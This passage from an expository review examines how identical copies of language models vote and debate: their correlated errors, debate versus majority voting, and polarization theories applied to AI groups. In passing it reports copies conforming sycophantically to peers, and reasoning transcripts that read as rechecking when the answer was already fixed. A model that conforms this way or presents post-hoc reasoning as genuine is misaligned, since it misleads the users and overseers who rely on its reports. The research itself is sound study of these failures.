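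Deliberation tended to raise the juries' dollar awards. This severity shift differs from group polarization. When the juries instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is the usual pattern of polarization.

Averaging may also contribute to the higher awards, alongside rhetorical asymmetry. Suppose five jurors propose $100,000 and the sixth proposes $1 million. The median is $100,000 but the mean is $250,000, so a jury that settled on the mean would award well above the median even if every argument were equally persuasive. Because awards can't go below zero but have no upper limit, a few very high proposals could have this effect in many juries.

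A different kind of asymmetry can arise when people decide on one scale but argue on another. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, studied groups deciding how much to bet on a football game. The decision is an amount of money, but the discussion is mostly about how likely a team is to win. In their model, someone who thinks a bet has probability p of winning should bet

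w = (2p - 1) / (8αp(1 - p)),

where α measures how much the person dislikes risk. As the probability rises, the best bet rises faster and faster. This means that two people with large bets can be far apart in dollars while almost agreeing about the probability.

Suppose three people want to bet $1, $4 and $7. With the researchers' α of 0.067, these bets correspond to probabilities of about 57, 72 and 80 percent. The middle person is $3 from each of the others, but only 8 percentage points from the highest bettor and 15 from the lowest. In the model, the upper two therefore agree first, at $5.50, and the third person then goes along with the majority. The average rises from $4 to $5.50, even though all three were equally stubborn and nobody needed to hear a new argument.

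Gabbay and colleagues tested the idea with knowledgeable American football fans, who each had $7 to bet for charity. Groups of three who had backed the same team discussed the game online for at least 20 minutes and then placed their final bets. A bet on the favourite won only if the favourite won by more than the point spread, the margin bookmakers expected. Otherwise, a bet on the underdog won. The results cover the 160 groups whose members all settled on the same amount.

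| Groups | Number | Average change in bet |
|---|---|---|
| Backing the underdog | 56 | +$0.19 (not significant) |
| Backing the favourite | 104 | +$1.44 |
| Favourite, first bets close together | 44 | +$0.92 |
| Favourite, first bets far apart | 60 | +$1.82 |
| Favourite, outer two could message only the middle member | 67 | +$1.07 |
| Favourite, all three could message each other | 37 | +$2.10 |

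The groups backing the underdog barely changed their bets, even though they were just as like-minded as the groups backing the favourite. The researchers think this is because fans find it easier to discuss who will win the game than whether the margin will beat the spread. People who back the favourite generally agree that it will win, and the two members with the highest bets are especially close on that question. People who back the underdog may disagree about who will win, since the underdog can lose narrowly and still win the bet. The middle member's view is then about as close to one partner's as to the other's, so the group has no consistent reason to settle on a higher bet.

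This is a problem for the older theories. Underdog backers presumably had different arguments to share, and a norm of boldness should have raised their bets too. The researchers had also told participants that everyone in their group had picked the same team, which might have encouraged them to identify with one side. But a supporter of persuasive arguments theory could reply that most familiar arguments about a game concern which team is better, so they help the favourite whichever team the group backed. That reply is close to the researchers' own explanation. The experiment covered only six games and one kind of decision, so it is stronger evidence that like-mindedness isn't always enough for polarization than that this model explains polarization in general.

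### What the explanations predict for copies

None of these theories was about language models, so their predictions for copies are inferences. They are still useful because they differ on when copies should shift and by how much.

Copies share one pool of arguments because they have the same weights, but a single answer contains only some of that pool. Suppose a model can produce all ten favourable arguments and writes three in each answer. If its rating reflects every argument it could have written, every copy starts at +8 and discussion changes nothing. If its rating reflects only the arguments it wrote, three copies that choose arguments at random will produce six or seven different ones on average, and reading each other's answers will make them more extreme.

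Even in that second case, a copy could have reached the same position alone by listing more arguments. A copy that thinks for longer can often produce the arguments another copy would raise, whereas a person can't retrieve an argument that only a colleague knows. Persuasive arguments theory therefore predicts that a group of identical copies will shift little more than single copies do in a reflection control, where each reconsiders alone. Giving the copies different documents would recreate the human situation, because each would then know something the others could not produce.

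Social comparison should have less effect on copies than on people. A copy has no evident reputation to protect, and it usually won't meet the other copies again. But the model learned from text by people who cared about their reputations, and it may reproduce their habit of going one step further than the last speaker. Researchers could test for social comparison by showing copies each other's ratings without reasons. A shift would not prove that social comparison caused it, because a copy that sees a rating of 6 may generate arguments for a 6, as Burnstein and Vinokur thought people did.

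Self-categorization may carry over more easily, because a few words in a prompt can tell a copy which group it belongs to. The model was trained on a lot of text in which members of a political party, for example, express that party's typical views. If a copy has the label before its first answer, though, the label should already affect that answer, so discussion should add less. The theory predicts a larger shift when copies learn only during the discussion that they are on the same side, or that they face a rival group.

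The football model predicts almost no shift if all the copies start with the same answer, because there is then no closer pair to form a majority. If random sampling or different personas spread out their first answers, the shift should grow with the spread. The kind of asymmetry found in the mock juries should instead move the copies in the same direction whichever side they start on. For example, if training has made a model better at arguing for caution, its copies should move towards caution. This would look like group polarization to a researcher who tested only issues on which the copies already leaned towards caution.

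Double counting is the strongest reason to expect copies to become extreme. If one copy's answer justifies odds of 3 to 1, ten independent answers of the same quality would justify odds of 59,049 to 1, but ten answers from copies that make the same errors would justify only 3 to 1. The right figure for real copies is between the two, but a copy whose prompt describes the others only as "other agents" cannot tell how far to discount their agreement. If it treats their answers as independent, it will become too confident, and more so as the group grows.

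Experimenters could separate these possibilities by changing one feature of a discussion at a time.

| If this causes the shift | The shift should shrink when | The shift should grow when |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | each copy lists every argument it can before its first rating | each copy reads different documents |
| Social comparison | copies see reasons but no ratings | copies see that the others' ratings are higher than they had estimated |
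| Identifying with a side | the prompt does not mention groups | the discussion introduces a rival group |
| The football model's asymmetry | all the first answers are the same | the first answers are further apart |
| Double counting | the software merges repeated arguments into one | more peers repeat the same argument |

In a test for double counting, a copy that sees several peers repeat an argument might also shift because it conforms to the majority. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a copy that already agrees with its peers. If it holds +1 and sees two others give +1 for the same reasons, conformity would leave it at +1, while double counting would move it towards +3.

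## How alike are copies before they exchange a word?

Double counting misleads a group of copies more when their answers repeat each other more. Researchers therefore need to know how much the copies agree before discussion, which also gives them a baseline for measuring the effect of discussion.

### What a group of correlated voters is worth

Suppose n voters each estimate a number, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one voter's error is no help in predicting another's. If r is 1, they always err together. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

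n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

independent estimates. This is the effective number of independent voters, and it goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965.

If each error has a variance of 1, the average of m independent errors has a variance of 1/m. If n errors have a pairwise correlation of r, their sum contains n variances of 1 and n(n - 1) covariances of r, so their average has a variance of (1 + (n - 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for m gives the formula. As more voters are added, m rises toward 1/r but never exceeds it.

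| Correlation of errors | 3 voters | 10 voters | 30 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 7.69 | 10 |
| 0.591 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, 30 voters are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones. At 0.906, a figure measured for copies of one model, they are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.274, or about 1.10. Using a thousand copies would barely raise that result.

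### Estimates that miss in the same direction

The figure of 0.906 comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models, before any copy saw another's answer. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too low has an error of -2, and averaged each team's answers on the same scale.

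Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across the questions, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.591, a group of 30 is worth about 1.65 independent voters.

Yet when Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated. Each copy's answer was a separate draw from the same distribution, whose centre was usually far from the truth. Suppose the right answer is 10 million and three copies say 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 100,000, a hundredth of the right answer.

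Teams of 30 copies therefore had a typical error only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's, and 5.4 percent smaller at best. If the answers had been spread just as widely but centered on the right number, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by 74 to 79 percent.

Mixing models helped a little. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than the average of those models' single-model teams. But none of 4,928 mixed teams significantly beat the best single-model team. Some models were much more accurate than others, so replacing copies of the best model with weaker models raised error more than the added variety reduced it.

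These were small, open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. The task was also so hard for them that, depending on the model, a single answer was off by a factor of more than 100 on 30 to 63 percent of the questions. On a set of only 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the typical correlation was lower, at about 0.76, and one model's teams of 30 cut its error by 21.7 percent. Averaging works when a model's answers scatter around roughly the right value, so the figure of 1.10 does not hold for copies in every setting.

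### Better models with less backup

Yes-or-no decisions show the same pattern. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In their statistical model, each voter has a hidden score for every case and votes according to whether that score passes a cutoff. The hidden scores of repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

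Their model also has a limit that extra votes can't overcome. If each voter is right with probability p and the hidden scores correlate at ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(-Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With voters who are right 80 percent of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent to about 14 and then stops. With a correlation of 1, it stays at 20 percent.

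*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), a study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, suggests that this problem does not disappear as models improve. It included Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than any in the Fermi study. Hanabi players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints from the others. In the study, each of four players followed one of two hidden conventions. Under one, a hint about colour means "play your newest card of this colour" and a hint about number means "keep these cards". The other reverses the meanings. Copies of a model separately read the record of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player used.

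Each player has three teammates who need to read them correctly. If one teammate gets the convention wrong, another may still save the player's important cards, unless all three are wrong. These results cover players who had received a hint, which is the only evidence of their convention.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
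| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies were all wrong more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate how many independent observers of the same accuracy would all be wrong as often as the copies were. On this measure, which differs from Kish's, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. Much of the gain in accuracy came from removing scattered errors that another copy might have caught. Most of the remaining errors were shared by all three copies.

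Longer reasoning did not help either. At its maximum setting, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers.

### Hard questions, common training and identical weights

Copies may make the same error because the question would mislead almost anyone, because all language models learn from similar text, or because the copies have identical weights. Only the last cause is specific to copies.

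Voters who answer separately can still tend to be wrong together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three voters each have a 90 percent chance of being wrong on half the questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest. All three are wrong 72.9 percent of the time on the hard questions and 0.1 percent on the easy ones, which averages 36.5 percent. If every question were equally hard and each voter were still wrong half the time overall, all three would be wrong 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of the time.

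Beaumaster and Schrater estimated this effect in Hanabi with a model that included only how hard each player was to read and how accurate each language model was. For Opus 5.5, it predicted that three copies would all be wrong roughly 11 times as often as independent observers, counting players with and without hints. The actual figure was 18.6 times, or 1.66 times the prediction. This excess was specific to copies of Opus 5.5, and two of the weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed none.

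Most of the shared failure in Hanabi came from the difficulty of reading certain players. However, the researchers estimated difficulty from the language models' own answers, so a player whom only language models misread would also count as difficult. For example, when a player had received no hint, most copies chose convention A, which the prompt listed first. The analysis would count a habit like this as difficulty, even though it may come from training.

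People are a useful comparison because they share no weights. Beaumaster and Schrater examined image labels from 2,571 people and found that three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independence would predict. For judgments of the emotion in short video clips, the figure was 2.7. Hard questions can therefore produce a lot of shared error without copying.

The effect of shared training is harder to isolate. Different models often choose the same wrong answer. Similar training text would produce this agreement, but so could a tempting wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In the set with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three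 wrong options. In the set with up to ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This may reflect similar training data, but accurate models may also make few errors except on misleading or faulty questions.

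The effect appears in specialised knowledge too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure appears to measure the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for pairs in Kim and colleagues' study. If only two models failed a question, for instance, the figure would be at least 50 percent even if they chose different options.

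Some of the hardest legal questions referred to a document the models had not received, or to a ruling issued after their training. One had a faulty answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Failures on these questions are weak evidence about the effects of shared training, since even a model trained on entirely different text would struggle with them.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the legal questions. That was much better than the models' average of about 75 percent, but below the best model's 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, despite the gain over a typical model. If the models' errors had been independent, 15 voters with 75 percent accuracy would have reached a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. Correlated errors removed much of the possible benefit of voting, and the weaker models also lowered the vote's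 accuracy.

Even different models can all choose the same wrong answer without any discussion. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports how 37 models, now old, answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Every model got the same 160 questions wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of those questions, and 36 did so on six others.

The clearest evidence for an effect of identical weights is that copies resemble each other more than different models do on the same questions. In the Fermi study, the correlation was 0.906 between copies and 0.591 between different models, so roughly two-thirds of the similarity between copies was also present between models with different weights. Li and Hai found a similar gap. In Hanabi, three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong about a hinted player 9.0 percent of the time. For three of four different Claude models, the figure was 7.5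 percent, even though the four were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5.

Coming from the same family has a less consistent effect than having the same weights. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared the errors of 276 pairs of models after adjusting for question difficulty and model ability. The two pairs with the most similar remaining errors were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect, and in the Colombian study, models of similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same company did.

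### When there is no right answer

A request for a slogan or a metaphor has no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are to each other. They use a program to convert each text into a list of numbers and calculate the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between answers from one model was above 0.8. Average similarities between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

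That comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the full set did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for shared topics and vocabulary.

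When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People might do the same, since the metaphor is ancient. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so there is no human baseline.

The number of distinct ideas matters more for group polarization than the similarity score does, because copies that start with the same idea have few new arguments to exchange.

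### What random sampling and personas add

Random sampling makes copies disagree more, but it does less to make them independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. On a typical question, the middle half of a team's estimates spanned a factor of about 1.3 at the lower temperature and about 2.7 at the higher one. Yet the accuracy of the team's average changed by about 1 percent at most. The answers still scattered around the same wrong number, though a user who saw the wider range might think the group was considering more possibilities.

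Different instructions could do more, because they can change how a model approaches a question. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each model in a team of five a different way of breaking the problem into parts. Error fell by 4.6 percent, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts tested. The team also contained different models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instructions would help identical copies.

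Beaumaster and Schrater tried to break the copies' habit of choosing convention A by swapping the two labels for half of each team. The copies no longer shared a default answer, but they still misread many of the same players. In all 12 comparisons, their teams did worse in the game than teams whose members made equally many errors, but independently. Three of these differences were statistically significant.

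The evidence on personas is thinner. Schaeffer and colleagues told every model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers varied more in wording, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to rule out chance. Every model received the same persona, so the experiment didn't test what happens when each copy has a different one.

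Personas can change a model's opinions much more than its factual answers. If a prompt tells one copy to support a tax and another to oppose it, they will probably start on opposite sides even if the model would favour the tax without a persona. The group's range of opinions and initial lean then reflect the personas the experimenter assigned. To find the model's own lean, an experimenter also has to ask copies without personas.

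## What happens when copies debate a question that has a right answer?

When a question has a right answer, people can easily mistake a more united group for a more accurate one, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent, so the majority is right in 64.8 percent. All three are wrong in 0.4³ = 6.4 percent. Now suppose they see each other's answers and anyone in the minority switches.

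| | Independent answers | Everyone adopts the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average member is right | 60% | 64.8% |
| Majority is right | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| All three agree | 28% | 100% |
| All three are wrong | 6.4% | 35.2% |

The group's decisions are as good as before, but the average member's score rises by 4.8 points, and a researcher who looked only at that average might credit the discussion with the gain. Unanimity also becomes a weaker sign that the group is right. Before the exchange, 77 percent of unanimous groups were right (21.6 out of 28). Afterwards every group is unanimous, and only 65 percent are right.

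Conformity helps the average member here because each voter is right more often than not. If each were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 35.2 percent of the time, and adopting its answer would make the average member less accurate.

### If copies only count answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate doesn't change the average copy's chance of being right. In their model, each copy has points for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's points. After reading a round of answers, it adds one point to each answer for every copy that gave that answer.

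Suppose three copies each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60 percent of the time. Every copy then counts all three answers, including its own.

| Right answers in the first round | How often this happens | Chance that each copy is right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
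| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each row happens, is exactly 60 percent. This process is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. A lucky first round makes the copies more likely to be right and an unlucky one makes them less likely, but these effects cancel out.

In this example, the group's vote gets slightly worse after the exchange, going from right 64.8 percent of the time to 64.2 percent. All three copies now have the same points, so they tend to be right or wrong together. They all agree on a wrong answer 7.8 percent of the time, up from 6.4 percent.

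The theorem's most important assumption is that copies respond only to the number of peers behind each answer, so a correct proof counts the same as a lucky guess. Supporters of debate expect it to help because good reasons should persuade more than bad ones, but the model leaves that possibility out. The theorem therefore describes what happens if reasons don't favour the truth, and only experiments can show whether they do. It also requires each copy's chance of being right to match the average among the peers it reads, which is automatically true for identical copies that all read each other.

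Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer is the one each voter is most likely to give, a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. In the Fermi study, the copies' answers often scattered around a wrong number. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it.

In the experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine and formal logic. The accuracies are averages across the benchmarks, for debates in which every copy read all the other copies' responses.

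| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, two rounds of debate did better than a single copy, but a vote without debate did better still. Comparing debate only with a single copy would have made it look useful. Choi and colleagues also tried letting copies read only some of their peers' answers and having a central copy combine the answers. Neither arrangement beat the vote on average.

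They report that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with that, because debate seems to have made the Qwen model much less accurate. A single copy was right 81 percent of the time and a vote without debate was right 99 percent of the time, but after three rounds of debate the group was right only 67 percent of the time.

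### When every copy has the same misconception

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a different theory, in which debate amplifies whatever idea the copies already favour. They suppose that a model infers the idea underlying a question (a "latent concept") and answers according to that idea. Their main assumption is that the idea alone determines the response, so the wording of the question and the peers' answers matter only because they affect which idea the model infers.

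Under this assumption, the weight that a copy gives to an idea θ after reading n responses is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ).

The first two terms are the weight it would have given the idea without reading any responses. Each response then multiplies that weight by how likely the response would be if the idea were correct.

Suppose the copies debate whether bats are blind. The model favours the popular saying over the biology by odds of 1.5 to 1, and a "yes" is twice as likely from the saying as from the biology. Through the double counting described earlier, three "yes" responses raise the odds to 1.5 × 2³ = 12 to 1, and the saying's probability from 60 to 92 percent. If one of the three is instead a "no", which is twice as likely from the biology as from the saying, the odds still rise to 3 to 1.

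Estornell and Liu prove that as a group of identical copies grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea falls to zero. They also show that enough similar responses will outweigh the question itself. A third theorem shows that the group's expected accuracy falls as more members share a misconception, which is a wrong idea that, according to the model, explains most questions of some kind better than the right one does. Different models might share a misconception only in part, but identical copies all have it if one does.

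Under the same formula, debate can help when responses differ. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) restates the formula for debates among copies as well as among different models, and says that diverse responses can strengthen a correct idea while correlated ones reinforce a shared error.

These theorems are weaker evidence against debate than they may seem. The first two describe groups that grow without limit, while most experiments use between three and ten copies. The misconception theorem compares groups with more and fewer misled members. It doesn't compare debate with voting, which would also give the wrong answer if the copies shared a misconception.

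The theories do disagree about how debate affects the average copy's accuracy. In the points model, it should stay the same. If Estornell and Liu are right, debate should raise it on questions that most copies already get right and lower it on questions that most get wrong, much as in the example where everyone adopts the majority answer.

### Three copies with and without peers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with a vote and with a reflection control. They wrote or collected 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral values, and safety. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer, which could be a fact, a moral judgment, or the behaviour a developer would want, such as refusing a harmful request.

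Three copies of a model first answered alone, then answered again in three more rounds. In the debate, each copy received its own previous response and those of the other two. In the reflection control, each copy received the same message without the others' responses. The researchers ran the experiment separately with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

| Difference in percentage points | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
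|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

For Qwen and Gemma, debate produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy over the first vote, but it was unclear whether debate was more accurate than reflection, or revising alone. For Llama, the gain over the first vote was too small to distinguish from zero, but debate was more accurate than reflection because reflection made the model less accurate.

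These figures cover non-numerical questions where the software could read every copy's answer at the start and end of the debate. On a wider set of questions, debate appeared to score about three points higher than the vote. Much of that apparent gain arose because the software counted unreadable answers as wrong, and these were most common in the first round.

Accuracy hardly changed, but in all three models, the copies all agreed on a wrong answer more often under debate than under reflection. The rate rose from 6.6 to 9.8 percent of questions for Qwen and from 11.8 to 19.2 percent for Llama. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8 percent of questions, so about nine in ten of its wrong decisions were unanimous. The share for Llama was nearly as high.

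Llama did worst on knowledge questions, which are the closest to ordinary questions of fact. Its accuracy fell from 75.7 percent in the first vote to 71.6 percent after debate, and the rate of unanimous wrong answers was 22.9 percent, compared with 11.0 percent under reflection. The overall average does not show this loss because of gains on safety questions.

Most of the agreement came from copies joining the majority. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model. This is close to the example in which everyone adopts the majority answer, although a lone copy sometimes won over the other two. When the original majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups both ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76 percent of the time. Under reflection, the figures were 54 percent for Qwen and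 43 percent for Llama.

The researchers also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups that started out disagreeing, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous after debating, compared with 35 to 37 percent after reflecting. On questions with reference answers, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three copies that had reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. The formula for the effective number of voters gives correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 between debaters and about 0.21 to 0.38 between copies that reflected.

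The figures for reflection leave out every question on which the copies agreed from the start, which makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. Across all the questions with reference answers, the copies were equivalent to between 1.27 and 1.62 independent voters after three rounds of reflection. After debate, they were equivalent to 1.07 in every model, so debate removed most of the little independence they had.

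Longer debates produced much more text but few further changes of answer. In 90 percent of Qwen groups, no copy changed its answer after the first round of debate, though the responses kept getting longer. Under reflection, answers stayed fixed after the first round in 80 percent of groups, so most of this stability did not depend on peers. The difference was much larger for Llama, with answers staying fixed in 70 percent of groups under debate and 14 percent under reflection.

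On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 40 to 57 percent of groups unanimously held a wrong answer after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 9 to 21 percent after twelve rounds of reflection. These percentages are based on only about 45 groups per model, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

### Changing an answer before writing the reasons

Batra and colleagues also tested whether copies work out a new answer as they write or have effectively chosen it before they start writing. They stopped a copy after it had read its peers' responses but before it wrote any reasoning, added the opening words of the final answer to its text, and recorded which option the model gave the highest probability. The results below cover only cases where the copy later changed its previous answer.

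| Model | Forced answer already matched the new one, in debate | Same, in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Roughly half to two-thirds of the changes of answer during debate were therefore predictable before the copy began its explanation. In many cases the model already favoured the new answer before it wrote any reasoning, although a reader of the transcript might think the copy had rechecked the problem and found its mistake. The other changes appeared only as the copy wrote, so its reasoning may have mattered more there.

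This doesn't show that copies ignore arguments, because the copy had already read the peers' reasons as well as their conclusions when the researchers forced it to answer. In a separate test on Qwen, they removed either the reasons or the final answer lines from the peers' responses. The reasons alone multiplied the odds that the copy would prefer the peer's answer by about 3.7, and the answer lines alone by about 1.8. But reasons often give away the conclusion, so their stronger effect doesn't prove that the copy judged their quality.

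The researchers tested whether the delay before the forced answer could explain the gap between debate and reflection. The gap remained when they added neutral filler text, but it shrank from 43 points to 4.6 when they added the model's reasoning about a different question. This was mainly because the figure for reflection rose from 22.3 to 48.0 percent. The unrelated reasoning may have disturbed the copy's previous answer, which makes this control harder to interpret than the filler text.

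### Ten copies and three explanations for failure

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested larger groups on harder questions. Ten copies answered alone, revised twice and then voted. In the debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine others. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

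| Test and model | One copy | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

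In the first row, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single copy, but control copies that revised alone did slightly better, as did those that read reasoning about unrelated problems. The unrelated reasoning might have included useful examples of arithmetic, but the results still suggest that the improvement did not come from peers' work on the actual problem.

Debate was less accurate than revising alone in all six comparisons. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Some of the others may also be less certain than the reported tests imply, because the analysis appears to count three runs of the same question as three separate questions. With Qwen, debate trailed by six points on MMLU-Hard, but that gap depends heavily on one run in which debate scored 54 percent, compared with 63 and 65 percent in the other two. With Ministral, debate trailed by almost 28 points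 on GSM-Hard, a gap too large for these doubts to matter.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the results to three kinds of failure, one of which they call sycophantic conformity. Their main evidence for it is that up to 85.5 percent of copies "adopted" the most common peer answer. This measure appears to include copies that already held that answer. Where it reached 85.5 percent, agreement was already 87.2 percent before the copies had read anything. In the control with unrelated reasoning, the measure was about 24 to 25 percent, which is what chance would produce on questions with four options.

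The comparison with copies that revised alone is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, an average of 67.6 percent of Llama copies gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 46.5 percent after revising alone. For Qwen, the figures were 83.5 and 73.0 percent. Peers therefore made these copies agree more, but by much less than one might infer from the 85.5 percent figure.

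The second failure is contextual fragility, in which reading other responses disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral copies that had a right answer on GSM-Hard lost it 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' responses. Agreement fell to 42.3 percent, compared with 55.2 percent among copies that revised alone, so ordinary conformity does not explain the losses.

An early trial on MMLU-Hard shows how a limit on response length can look like a failure of debate. The researchers first limited each response to 350 tokens, or pieces of text. Ministral wrote so much after reading its peers' responses that 82 percent of its own were cut off before they gave a readable answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, this problem disappeared and debate's deficit shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. The token limit probably doesn't explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where nearly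 every answer was readable.

The third explanation is consensus collapse, in which at least one copy has the right answer but the group votes for another. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one copy had the right answer after debate on 53.0 percent of problems, but the group voted for it on only 20.7 percent. The researchers treat this 32.3-point gap as knowledge the group discarded.

On multiple-choice questions, the gap partly measures guessing. If ten copies each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger when copies revised alone than when they debated (41.7 points versus 24.3 for Llama). Revising alone left more variety in the answers, including more lucky guesses.

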